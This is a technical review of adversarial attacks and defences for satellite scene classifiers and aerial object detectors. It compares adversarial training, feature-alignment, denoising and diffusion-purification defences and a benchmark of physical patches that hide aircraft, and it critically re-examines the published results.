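| Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial | Int | Int-Adv | Int2 | Int2-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 71.5 | 61.0 | 46.2 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 28.4 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 31.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 17.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

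An invisible change of two brightness steps (2/255) ruins the ordinary network's accuracy on both datasets. On EuroSAT, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.5 points but raises accuracy under an attack of that size by almost 60 points. Most of this advantage is gone by 6/255.

A classifier that assigns every image to the largest class scores about 11% on EuroSAT and 4% on AID, and no attack can change its output. The adversarially trained network falls below this baseline at 6/255 on both datasets. Int2-Adv is still well above it on EuroSAT at 8/255, with 26%, but only slightly above it on AID at 10/255, with 6.7%.

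AID is probably harder to defend than EuroSAT because it has three times as many classes and only about 230 training images per class, compared with 1,900. The attacker can also change 120,000 values per image, compared with about 12,000 in EuroSAT.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The variants that are most robust at large budgets are also the least accurate on clean images. On EuroSAT, clean accuracy falls from 88% with ordinary training to 45.5% with Int-Adv. On AID, it falls from 71.5% to 40.7% with Int2-Adv.

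Some loss of accuracy on clean images is to be expected. Land-cover classes often differ in faint textures and slight shifts of colour, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase or reverse any cue weaker than that. A robust network has to ignore such cues, even though they are useful on clean images. In one example from Tasneem and Islam, both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network label a river scene "annual crop" under attack. The map-based variants label it correctly, and their heat maps hardly change.

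Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Take EuroSAT and a budget of 8/255. Compared with adversarial training, Int2-Adv gains 22.5 points on attacked images and loses 32.1 on clean ones. It labels more images correctly overall only if the attacker perturbs at least 59% of them. For most uses of satellite images that is far too pessimistic, although an attacker who cares about a few particular sites would change the calculation. (Adversarial training has a cost on clean images in detectors as well, and there it comes out of AP.)

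### Augmentation, and a result that doesn't hold up

Tasneem and Islam tried to recover clean accuracy by training on altered copies of the images (augmentation). They compared traditional changes, such as rotating, shifting, zooming and flipping, with SaliencyMix, which cuts the most eye-catching patch out of one image, pastes it into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. The table shows EuroSAT accuracy on clean images before the slash and under PGD at 8/255 after it.

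| Training | No augmentation | Traditional | SaliencyMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 / 0 | 91.0 / 0 | 91.0 / 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 80.5 / 3.5 | 75.0 / 6.7 | 76.0 / 7.0 |
| Int | 52.5 / 19.0 | 57.0 / 27.0 | 80.0 / 4.0 |
| Int-Adv | 45.5 / 24.5 | 52.0 / 31.2 | 53.0 / 28.7 |
| Int2 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 60.0 / 29.0 | 80.0 / 27.6 |
| Int2-Adv | 48.4 / 26.0 | 53.0 / 32.0 | 52.0 / 29.0 |

Int2 with SaliencyMix appears to avoid the trade-off, with 80% clean accuracy and 27.6% under attack. Tasneem and Islam conclude from results like this one that map-based training with SaliencyMix gives the best balance, but I don't think their other results support that conclusion.

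They also attacked the SaliencyMix networks with FGSM and BIM. At 8/255, Int2's accuracy was 12% under FGSM and 3.8% under BIM. BIM is nearly the same attack as PGD, and a 200-step attack should not be weaker than a single-step one, so either PGD failed on this network or the PGD figures belong to a different one. The lowest figure, 3.8%, is therefore the one to use. Int with SaliencyMix has almost the same result, with 4% accuracy under PGD and the same 80% clean accuracy. Both networks seem to have gained clean accuracy by losing robustness at large perturbation budgets.

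Int2-Adv with SaliencyMix shows a similar discrepancy, with 29% accuracy under PGD and 9.2% under BIM. Its BIM results can't be quite right either, because they show 58% accuracy at 2/255, above the 52% on clean images. Int-Adv is the only robust variant whose figures agree, with 28.7% under both PGD and BIM and 34.3% under FGSM. So the best-supported result on EuroSAT is roughly 53% accuracy on clean images and 29% at 8/255, and the trade-off remains.

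Traditional augmentation helped more than its prominence in the paper suggests. It raised accuracy for all four map-based variants, by 4.5 to 8.5 points on clean images and 5.5 to 8 points under attack at 8/255, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points for plain adversarial training. There are no FGSM or BIM results for these networks, so they can't be checked in the same way.

On AID, neither kind of augmentation made much difference. With SaliencyMix, Int2-Adv's accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.9% on clean images and from 10.6% to 11% at 8/255. The BIM results for AID are supposed to describe the SaliencyMix networks, but they match the PGD results for the networks without augmentation almost digit for digit, so they shouldn't count as a separate test.

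Tasneem and Islam describe FGSM and BIM as unseen attacks and present the results as evidence that the robustness transfers. Even with clean data, this would be a weak test because both attacks follow the same gradients as the PGD used in training. They acknowledge not testing other kinds of attack, such as patches.

### What a weak starting point limits

Clean accuracies of 88% on EuroSAT and 71.5% on AID are low. Helber and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that scored well above 90% on both, with somewhat more training data. A scene classifier that mislabels more than a quarter of clean AID images is too inaccurate to deploy.

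This matters most for the size of the trade-off. A small network may not have the capacity to fit both the clean images and all their perturbed versions, so gaining accuracy on one lowers it on the other. A larger network could lose much less clean accuracy, and the 40-point drop for Int-Adv might come mainly from using a network with only 170,000 weights. The order of the training methods might change too. The finding that ordinary training fails completely at small budgets is more likely to hold for larger networks, since large undefended networks also fail under white-box attacks.

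The experiments also provide little evidence about detector backbones, which are larger than this network and, unlike it, pretrained on ImageNet. The network's features each cover such a small area that it could recognise only the textures and parts of an airport, not the overall layout.

### Robust overfitting

An adversarially trained network can also fail because it memorises its training set. In a common pattern called robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but stalls and then falls on new ones. Clean accuracy on new images may keep improving, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy will miss the problem. The usual remedies are to stop training early, augment the images or add more data.

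Because overhead datasets are small, classifiers trained on them seem prone to losing adversarial robustness on new images. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this general problem in *On Adversarial Robust Generalization of DNNs for Remote Sensing Image Classification*.

In Tasneem and Islam's results on EuroSAT, traditional augmentation improved the robust accuracy of every defended network, as one would expect if there was some overfitting. AID has far fewer images per class, so overfitting should be worse there and augmentation should help more, but it barely helped. My guess is that the network was too small to fit AID, in which case more varied images would not do much. Robust accuracy on the training images would settle this, but Tasneem and Islam report it only for test images.

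Adding data is harder when labels are expensive. Xu and colleagues describe using self-supervised learning, in which the network learns from the images themselves, to include unlabeled overhead images in adversarial training. A Chinese study, *面向高光谱图像分类网络的对比半监督对抗训练方法* (roughly, "contrastive semi-supervised adversarial training for hyperspectral image classification networks"), combines a few labeled examples with unlabeled ones and reports average accuracy gains of around 5% over earlier semi-supervised methods. Other defences reconstruct, align or purify the inputs instead.

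### Adversarial training on hyperspectral images

Hyperspectral sensors record a spectrum for each pixel. The image of the University of Pavia that Zhang and colleagues use has 103 bands, from blue light to the near infrared. The task also differs from labeling an AID scene, because the classifier maps land cover by assigning a class to each location, such as asphalt, trees or bare soil.

Standard adversarial training works well, with 97.1% clean accuracy and 72.9% under AutoAttack, but the errors are concentrated in bare soil mislabeled as meadow. Of 4,729 bare soil examples, the network labeled 1,097 as meadow without an attack and 1,517 under attack. The spectra may explain this confusion. Grass reflects little visible light and a lot of near infrared, while soil's spectrum is fairly flat. The perturbation lowers soil's visible bands, tilting its spectrum upwards and making it look more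 like grass.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, AT-RA, applies RandAugment during adversarial training. Here, RandAugment picks operations at random from a pool of 11, including rotation, shearing, shifting and changes in brightness and contrast. On the same ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 94.1% under 50-step PGD and from 72.9% to 94.2% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 97.1% to 99.8%. Accuracy on bare soil under attack rose from 65.6% to 97.4%. Training took about eight times as long.

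Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with six hyperspectral classifiers on four datasets, and AT-RA improved accuracy under 50-step PGD in all 24 cases, by between 2.5 and 36.6 points. Clean accuracy fell in four cases, by less than one point each time. Hardly any single operation helped by itself, but robustness grew as the pool of operations got larger. Methods that blend images or cut and paste pieces of them, such as MixUp and CutMix, gave poor results, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to damage to the images' spatial structure. That fits the EuroSAT results, where rotating and flipping were at least as useful as pasting patches.

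The Pavia results are not enough to conclude that augmentation removes the trade-off for scenes, because Pavia has only nine classes, most of them easy to tell apart by spectrum, and its training and test examples come from the same image. AID has 30 scene classes photographed in different places, which are much harder to separate, and robust accuracies on it are correspondingly low.

A second method from Zhang and colleagues, AT-HARL, leaves the images unchanged and adds two loss terms meant to preserve the spectral differences between classes and strengthen the boundaries between them. It raised one network's accuracy on Pavia under 50-step PGD from 23.4% to 45.0%. With the network and budget held fixed, the best version of AT-HARL scored 92.9% on the Houston dataset under FGSM, 69.8% under 10-step PGD, 52.0% under 50-step PGD and 31.6% under AutoAttack. Tasneem and Islam did not run AutoAttack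 on EuroSAT or AID, so even their 200-step results may be too high.

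## Scene-classification defences that aim to keep clean accuracy

The most robust EuroSAT networks that Tasneem and Islam trained mislabeled about half of all clean images. Other groups have looked for defences that keep more of the clean accuracy. Some change the training so that clean and perturbed images produce similar features, while others leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the image before classifying it. Their published scores are much higher than those of plain adversarial training. But how much a score shows about robustness depends on which network the attacker used to compute the perturbations, and several of these papers don't make that clear.

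### How MIDANet works

*Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from domain adaptation, where a network trains on labeled images of one kind and must then work on unlabeled images of another. In its network, MIDANet, clean images are the labeled source domain and adversarial images are the unlabeled target domain.

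An encoder with four convolutional layers reduces each image to a single feature vector $z$ by pooling over the whole picture. The scene predictor, three fully connected layers, turns this vector into a label. It trains on clean images only, with the usual cross-entropy loss $L_P$. A third part, the domain discriminator, looks at the vector and guesses whether it came from a clean image or an adversarial one. Its loss is

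$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}[\log D(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim T}[\log(1 - D(z'))]$$

where $S$ is the set of clean images, $T$ the set of adversarial images, and $D$ the estimated probability that a vector is clean. The discriminator learns to lower this loss. The encoder has to learn to raise it, which it can do by making the two kinds of vector hard to tell apart. (Li and colleagues describe the two roles both ways round in different places, but only this version makes the features more alike.) If it works, a predictor that has only ever seen clean vectors should also cope with adversarial ones.

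This reasoning has a gap because the discriminator compares only the overall distributions of the two sets. If those match, an adversarial airplane image whose features land among those of clean beach images does not affect $L_D$. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this problem by using the true label of each perturbed image. These labels require no extra annotation, since an adversarial image has the same label as the clean image it came from. Li and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that MIDANet does not need them, on the grounds that labels are expensive.

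The fourth part is the mutual-information module. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The aim is for the encoder's output to retain as much information about the input as possible. Nobody can compute this sum directly for images, so two small networks estimate it. Each receives early features $l$ from the first layer and final features $g$ from the fourth. It learns to give a high score when both come from clean images, and a low score when the early features $l'$ come from an adversarial image. For the local network, which makes the comparison at every position in the first layer's grid, the loss is

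$$L_{LD} = \mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{sp}(-Q(l,g))] + \mathbb{E}_{S \times T}[\mathrm{sp}(Q(l',g))], \qquad \mathrm{sp}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$$

where $Q$ is the score. The global network has a loss $L_{GD}$ of the same form, but condenses the early features into one vector first. The full training loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{LD} + \beta L_{GD} + L_P + \gamma L_D$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Li and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 0.5$.

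The choice of pairs is odd. Methods of this kind normally take the mismatched features from a different image, which teaches the encoder to preserve what is particular to each image. Here the mismatch is between clean and adversarial features. Training the encoder to lower $L_{LD}$ therefore encourages it to keep adversarial features recognisable, which is the opposite of the domain discriminator's purpose. The two objectives may coexist because one acts mainly on early features and the other on final ones, but Li and colleagues don't discuss the conflict.

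### MIDANet's results

Li and colleagues tested MIDANet on UC Merced and two other small datasets, RSSCN7 (2,800 images in 7 classes) and SIRI-WHU (2,400 images in 12 classes). The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, MIDANet | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, MIDANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
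| RSSCN7 | above 86.2 | 86.2 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| SIRI-WHU | 86.9 | 86.1 | 63.1 | 77.5 | 85.4 |
| UC Merced | 82.8 | 80.9 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 80.3 |

MIDANet loses 0.8 points of clean accuracy on SIRI-WHU and 1.9 on UC Merced, and the attack lowers its accuracy by less than one further point on either dataset. Plain adversarial training is also less accurate on clean images, at 79.8% on RSSCN7 and 76.1% on UC Merced. On RSSCN7, removing the mutual-information module lowers MIDANet's accuracy to 82.7% on clean images and 80.8% under attack, but it keeps about two thirds of its lead over adversarial training under attack.

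A small trade-off remains. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives the domain discriminator more weight, increased accuracy under attack from 81.3% to 83.7% but lowered clean accuracy. At the recommended 0.5, accuracy under attack in this comparison was 82.5%, about a point below the main result, so differences that small probably mean little.

It is not entirely clear which attack and budget the averages in the table are for, but the budget is probably 0.03, which Li and colleagues used for the adversarial images in training. That is just under 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also tested FGSM at budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.1 and 0.3, and PGD at all of these except 0.01. On RSSCN7, MIDANet's accuracy was 86.2% on clean images, 85.1% under FGSM at 0.01 and 26.7% under FGSM at 0.3. On UC Merced, its clean accuracy was 80.9%, and it stayed at about 80% under FGSM up to 0.06,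 roughly 5 points above adversarial training. On SIRI-WHU, its accuracy fell sharply under FGSM at 0.1 and 0.3 and more gradually under PGD.

### An attack that undefended networks mostly survive

In the table's ordinary-training column, networks with no defence still label 63% to 74% of the attacked images correctly. Tasneem and Islam's ordinary networks scored 0% on both EuroSAT and AID at 8/255. The datasets and networks differ, but a proper white-box attack of this size should leave an undefended classifier with very little accuracy.

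Li and colleagues report a second, higher undefended baseline for RSSCN7, with accuracy of 85% at a budget of 0.03 and 51% at 0.06. They don't explain why accuracy at 0.03 is 85% here but 74.3% in the main comparison. If 85% is right, an undefended network does slightly better at 0.03 than MIDANet, which reaches 83.6%, and the defence can improve accuracy only at larger budgets.

Other details suggest that the attack was weak. On SIRI-WHU, PGD did less damage than FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. Li and colleagues set PGD's "iteration step" to 1, and if that means a single step, their PGD is hardly different from FGSM. MIDANet's precision and recall for the water class on SIRI-WHU are identical with and without the attack. Adversarial training, which should help a great deal, gains about one point on RSSCN7.

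Li and colleagues do not name the network whose gradients they used. They describe a set of adversarial images that they used only for testing under ordinary training, but for both training and testing under the other two methods. This suggests that all three methods shared one stored set. If so, MIDANet faced a transfer attack, and its 83.6% doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who has its weights. MIDANet also classifies each test image at six sizes, from half to 1.75 times the original. Resizing can blur a perturbation made for one size, so some of the robustness may come from this step. An adaptive attack would compute gradients through all six sizes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how MIDANet would perform against more sophisticated perturbations.

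### Reconstruction alongside adversarial training

*Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* (2023), or RDAT, is motivated by two problems with overhead datasets. They have few labeled images, which encourages overfitting, and many of their classes look alike. During adversarial training, RDAT pushes the features of different classes further apart so that a small perturbation is less likely to change the predicted class. It also uses a reconstruction network to remove perturbations from adversarial images, to give the classifier better training samples. This network combines Swin Transformer blocks, which relate distant parts of an image, with convolutions of several sizes, because objects on the ground vary widely in size.

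The abstract reports better results than other defences on UC Merced and AID, but it gives no scores and does not specify which model the attacks targeted or whether the reconstruction network still runs after training. If the network still runs, a complete white-box attack must pass through it as well as the classifier; otherwise, attacking the classifier alone is enough.

*Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, by Xu, Yu and Ghamisi, presents a similar but simpler defence and fully documents its test. They trained a denoiser, TGDN, on pairs of clean and I-FGSM images. Three losses penalise differences between the denoised and clean images in their pixels, their features in a fixed ResNet18 and that network's class probabilities. They tested TGDN on the stored UAE-RS images, which were made without taking the denoiser into account.

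On AID, the denoiser raised accuracy on adversarial images from 10.7% to 60.7% for ResNet-50 and from 14.2% to 65.6% for DenseNet201. ResNet18 reached only 24.2% on AID and 9.9% on UC Merced. The attacker's network was also a ResNet18, so this result is the closest to a white-box test. The defence mostly fails there, even though the attack does not account for the denoiser. Xu and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images after denoising.

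### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of the noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image with a moderate amount of random noise, to drown the perturbation:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

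Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise level $t$ rises. The model then removes the noise in $t$ steps, ideally along with the perturbation. The classifier needs no retraining, and in principle it keeps its clean accuracy if denoising does little damage to the image.

*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), or DDAP, adapts this to overhead images and adds a second stage inside the classifier. In the first stage, the diffusion model weakens the image's high spatial frequencies, where the perturbation dominates. To handle what remains, the second stage uses a statistical model of normal early features to measure how far a new image's features have shifted. It then randomly switches off feature channels, choosing vulnerable ones more often. The abstract describes a "favorable clean–robust balance" on UC Merced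 and AID. As with RDAT, it gives no scores and no indication of whether the attacks took either stage into account.

Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023) fully describe a simpler version, UAD-RS, in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* and test it on the same two datasets. They computed white-box attacks on each undefended classifier and then purified the resulting images. The table shows accuracy for DenseNet-121. Without purification, this classifier scores 96.2% on clean UC Merced images and 93.8% on clean AID images. PSGAN is an earlier defence that combines adversarial training with purification.

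| Defence | UC Merced, FGSM | UC Merced, I-FGSM | AID, FGSM | AID, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 1.6 | 46.1 | 0.02 |
| PSGAN | 87.9 | 29.7 | 83.1 | 58.2 |
| TGDN | 77.8 | 64.8 | 42.0 | 34.1 |
| UAD-RS | 81.7 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 59.4 |

PSGAN does best under FGSM on both datasets, but on UC Merced it loses 58 points when the attack becomes iterative. UAD-RS loses less accuracy but still ends 28 points below clean accuracy on UC Merced and 34 below on AID. On the stored Mixcut-Attack images, its accuracy falls further, to 40.5% on UC Merced and 31.5% on AID. These losses are large given that the attacker does not know about the cleaning step.

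Yu and colleagues don't report classification accuracy on clean images processed by UAD-RS either, so the method's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. To choose a noise level, UAD-RS tries 12 levels on 100 attacked images and keeps the one that brings their features closest to those of clean images. This requires a batch of images from the same attack, which a defender receiving a mixture of clean and attacked images would not have.

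### Attacking the complete system

Write the cleaning step as $P_r$, where $r$ stands for its random noise, and the classifier as $f$. Yu and colleagues looked for the perturbation that maximises $L(f(x+\delta), y)$ and then scored $f(P_r(x+\delta))$. An adaptive attacker would maximise the loss of the system that actually produces the label:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(P_r(x+\delta)), y)\right]$$

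The 68.6% for UAD-RS therefore applies only to an attacker who is unaware of the cleaning. An attacker who accounts for it could do much more damage, so the figure isn't comparable to robust accuracy measured with white-box PGD on an adversarially trained network.

Outside remote sensing, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined three purification defences that their developers had tested with BPDA, an attack that approximates the defence's hard-to-compute gradient. Under PGD with the real gradient of the whole process, robust accuracy dropped to 33.5%, 24.1% and 0%. The first two figures are far below those the developers had reported.

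A defence may still be vulnerable after passing tests that its developers call adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tailored to a particular defence. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, studied defences that run an optimisation while classifying an image. None significantly improved the robustness of the underlying fixed model, and some weakened it.

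None of this proves that DDAP or UAD-RS would fail. Nie and colleagues computed gradients through their cleaning process and still reported better results than adversarial training. They used the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the gradient instead of storing every step, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* advises against it. That paper recommends PGD, even over AutoAttack, with gradients computed through the full process and averaged over many draws of the random noise. *ADBM* (2024) saves memory by recomputing intermediate results when they are needed for the gradient. This is slow, but anyone who publishes a diffusion defence for scenes could now run the recommended test.

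### Which parts depend on a single label

The scene predictor is the most obvious part of MIDANet that a detector could not use. It would be replaced by a detection head, which has losses for classes, boxes and confidence. For this reason, Ci, Liu and colleagues treat all three losses together in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*.

The domain discriminator would also need rebuilding, because it only receives features averaged over the whole image. An airliner of 40 by 40 pixels covers 0.25% of an 800 by 800 image, so an attack could ruin the airliner's features while barely changing the average. A detector would need a discriminator that compares features at each location or in each candidate box. The local half of the mutual-information module already handles each location separately, but it compares each one with a single summary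 of the whole scene. Li and colleagues name object detection as a possible extension but have not tried it.

RDAT pushes classes apart, which assumes that each image belongs to one class. In a detector, it would have to separate the features of individual objects from one another and from the background. The reconstruction network outputs an image, so its architecture could stay the same, but any loss that depends on the classifier would have to change. In TGDN, the pixel loss carries over directly, while the loss on class probabilities has no equivalent without a way to compare two lists of boxes.

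Diffusion cleaning depends least on the label. Yu and colleagues also applied it to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. On the Vaihingen aerial images, the iterative CW attack cut the accuracy of one network, PSPNet, from 83.6% to 59.2%, and cleaning brought it back to 77.8%. This is encouraging for detection because segmentation also depends on location, but again the attack was not designed to account for the cleaning. The diffusion model also needs suitable training images. Training it on UC Merced instead of AID lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy on cleaned AID images under I-FGSM from 59.4% to 43.4%. A detector trained on DOTA would probably need a diffusion model trained on DOTA, and DDAP's second stage would need new statistics for the detector's backbone.

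Small objects are likely to be the main difficulty. Yu and colleagues found that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys detail. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* finds that adversarial damage increases with spatial frequency, which supports filtering the high frequencies, as DDAP does. But the edges of a car ten pixels long are also high-frequency detail. If purification blurs forty such cars, a classifier may still label the scene a parking lot, while a detector misses all forty. Classification accuracy on purified scenes would not reveal this loss, so a developer would have to measure AP on clean images before and after purification, separately for small objects.

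## A benchmark that tests both classifiers and detectors

Mei and colleagues measured the robustness of both classifiers and detectors in one study, attacking 23 scene classifiers trained on AID and 20 object detectors trained on DOTA. All the models were undefended. The study is a natural place to check whether robustness in one task goes with robustness in the other.

### Twenty-three classifiers under five attacks

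Nineteen of the classifiers are convolutional networks, from the lightweight MobileNet and ShuffleNet to ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet. The other four are Transformers, two versions each of Swin and ViT. Transformers cut an image into square pieces and compute how the pieces relate to one another. Mei and colleagues trained the classifiers on half of AID and kept the other 5,000 images for testing.

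Three of the attacks are FGSM, ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with a momentum term like the one in Mixcut-Attack. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, works differently because it has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

$$\min_{x^*} \|x^*-x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x)$$

Mei and colleagues computed each attack on each of the 23 classifiers and then tested the resulting images on all of them, which gives 23 white-box results and 506 transfer results per attack. The table lists the classifiers with the highest white-box accuracy.

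| Attack | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 | Swin-T |
| FGSM, small budget | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-S |
| FGSM, medium budget | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNet-152 |
| FGSM, large budget | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNet-152 |
| PGD, 10 steps | ResNeXt-50 | ShuffleNetV2-x2.0 | DenseNet-121 |
| MI-FGSM | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | ShuffleNetV2-x2.0 |
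| C&W | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNeXt-50 |
| AutoAttack | all below 0.05% | | |

ResNeXt-50 leads four of the tests, but AutoAttack reduced every classifier's accuracy to less than 0.05%, or at most two correct labels on 5,000 test images. Mei and colleagues ran the attacks under the same experimental settings, so ResNeXt-50's lead probably means that simpler attacks were slightly less effective at finding its errors, and is not evidence that the errors were absent.

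The ranking also changes with the size of the perturbation. The two ViT networks lead under small-budget FGSM and C&W, which both make small changes, but neither is in the top five at the medium or large FGSM budget. Most classifiers kept more than 50% accuracy under small-budget FGSM, but most fell below 30% as the budget grew. Mei and colleagues call the budgets small, middle and large without giving them as fractions of 255, so these figures can't be compared with Tasneem and Islam's.

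Some of the paper's conclusions fit its rankings poorly. Mei and colleagues describe MI-FGSM as the strongest attack in both white-box and transfer tests, yet some classifiers stayed above 0.05% accuracy under it and none did under AutoAttack. They also describe lightweight networks as easier to fool in white-box tests, but a ShuffleNet and a MobileNet are among the five most robust classifiers under PGD and MI-FGSM.

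Their finding that Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks also needs qualification. No Transformer ranks among the five most robust models in the white-box tests with PGD, MI-FGSM or the two larger FGSM budgets. The advantage is clearer in transfer tests, where perturbations computed on convolutional networks worked poorly on Transformers and vice versa. But 19 of the 23 substitute models were convolutional, so most of the attacks on Transformers were computed on convolutional networks. Perturbations from ResNet-50 transferred well to the other ResNets, which fits the pattern in UAE-RS that an attack's success depends heavily on how similar the target is to the substitute.

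### Twenty detectors under four patches

The detectors include two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, one-stage models such as SSD and seven versions of YOLO, and one detector with a Swin Transformer backbone. Mei and colleagues trained them on DOTA, cut into tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Instead of changing every pixel slightly, they attacked the detectors with four kinds of patch, all meant to hide aircraft:

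- A method that Thys and colleagues developed to hide people from detectors puts the patch on the target.
- AP-PA comes in two versions, with the patch either on the aircraft or beside it.
- The Contextual Background Attack (CBA) fills the ground around the aircraft with a pattern. In the physical tests, the aircraft cover part of the print.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, explain how AP-PA works. If $p$ is the patch and $M$ a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

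$$x^* = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot T(p)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. $T$ applies random noise, rotation, scaling and changes in lighting, so that the patch does not depend on one particular view. The patch also scales with its target. For an aircraft whose box is $w_t$ by $h_t$ pixels, the patch is a square with sides of $\sqrt{r\,w_t h_t}$, where $r$ is a fixed ratio of areas. At a ratio of 0.1, an airliner of 40 by 40 pixels would get a patch about 13 pixels wide.

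The attacker then adjusts the patch to lower the loss

$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{tv} + \beta L_{nps}$$

$L_{obj}$ comes from the detector's scores for whether boxes contain any object. $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture, and $L_{nps}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Lian and colleagues report that their patches cut AP by up to 87.86% when the attacker has access to the detector and by up to 85.48% when the attacker does not.

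Mei and colleagues trained their patches on RSOD, which has 4,993 aircraft in 446 images, and tested them both digitally and in print. The digital tests use AP. For the physical tests, they photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale and recorded each detector's mean confidence in detecting them, counting anything below 0.2 as a miss. The table gives this mean for seven detectors, each tested against patches trained on that same detector.

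| Detector | No patch | Thys, on aircraft | AP-PA, on aircraft | AP-PA, beside aircraft | CBA, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.179 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.746 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0 |
| FSAF | 0.851 | 0.528 | 0.588 | 0.723 | 0 |
| RepPoints | 0.875 | 0.410 | 0.346 | 0.680 | 0 |
| TOOD | 0.819 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.704 | 0 |
| ATSS | 0.710 | 0.505 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.074 |
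| VFNet | 0.921 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

Across these seven, average confidence falls from 0.86 to about 0.45 with either kind of patch on the aircraft, but only to 0.75 with an AP-PA patch beside it. CBA also leaves the aircraft unaltered, yet it lowers the average to 0.07. Where the pattern is therefore matters less than how it fills the surroundings, although CBA may also work better because it covers a larger area.

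CBA's success still depends on the detector used to compute it. A background computed on YOLOv5n hid all the aircraft from seven other detectors, including Cascade R-CNN and VFNet. One computed on YOLOv2, the weakest detector in the study, left SSD at 0.814 and four of the five YOLOv5 versions at about 0.89. (Mei and colleagues write that CBA kept all detectors below 0.208 in transfer tests, which their own results contradict.)

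### Comparing the rankings

A different detector leads under each patch:

| Attack | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AP on DOTA) | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer |
| Thys, on aircraft | Swin Transformer | YOLOv5 | Cascade R-CNN |
| AP-PA, on aircraft | Cascade R-CNN | FreeAnchor | YOLOv5 |
| AP-PA, beside aircraft | Faster R-CNN | FreeAnchor | Cascade R-CNN |
| CBA, background | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |

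These rankings appear to come from the physical tests. The CBA ranking, for example, follows mean confidence, which is 0.438 for VFNet, 0.264 for Faster R-CNN and 0.126 for Mask R-CNN. YOLOv5m's mean confidence of 0.422 should put it second, but YOLOv5 is missing from the top five.

Mean confidence is a weak basis for a ranking. VFNet's 0.438 could mean that it found half of the aircraft with high confidence, or all of them with confidence below the usual cut-off of 0.45. The measure also does not account for false alarms or misplaced boxes, and it favours detectors that give high scores in general. With an AP-PA patch beside the aircraft, SSD ranks fourth at 0.929. YOLOv5n is well below it at 0.764 but lost less confidence, 0.052 against 0.067.

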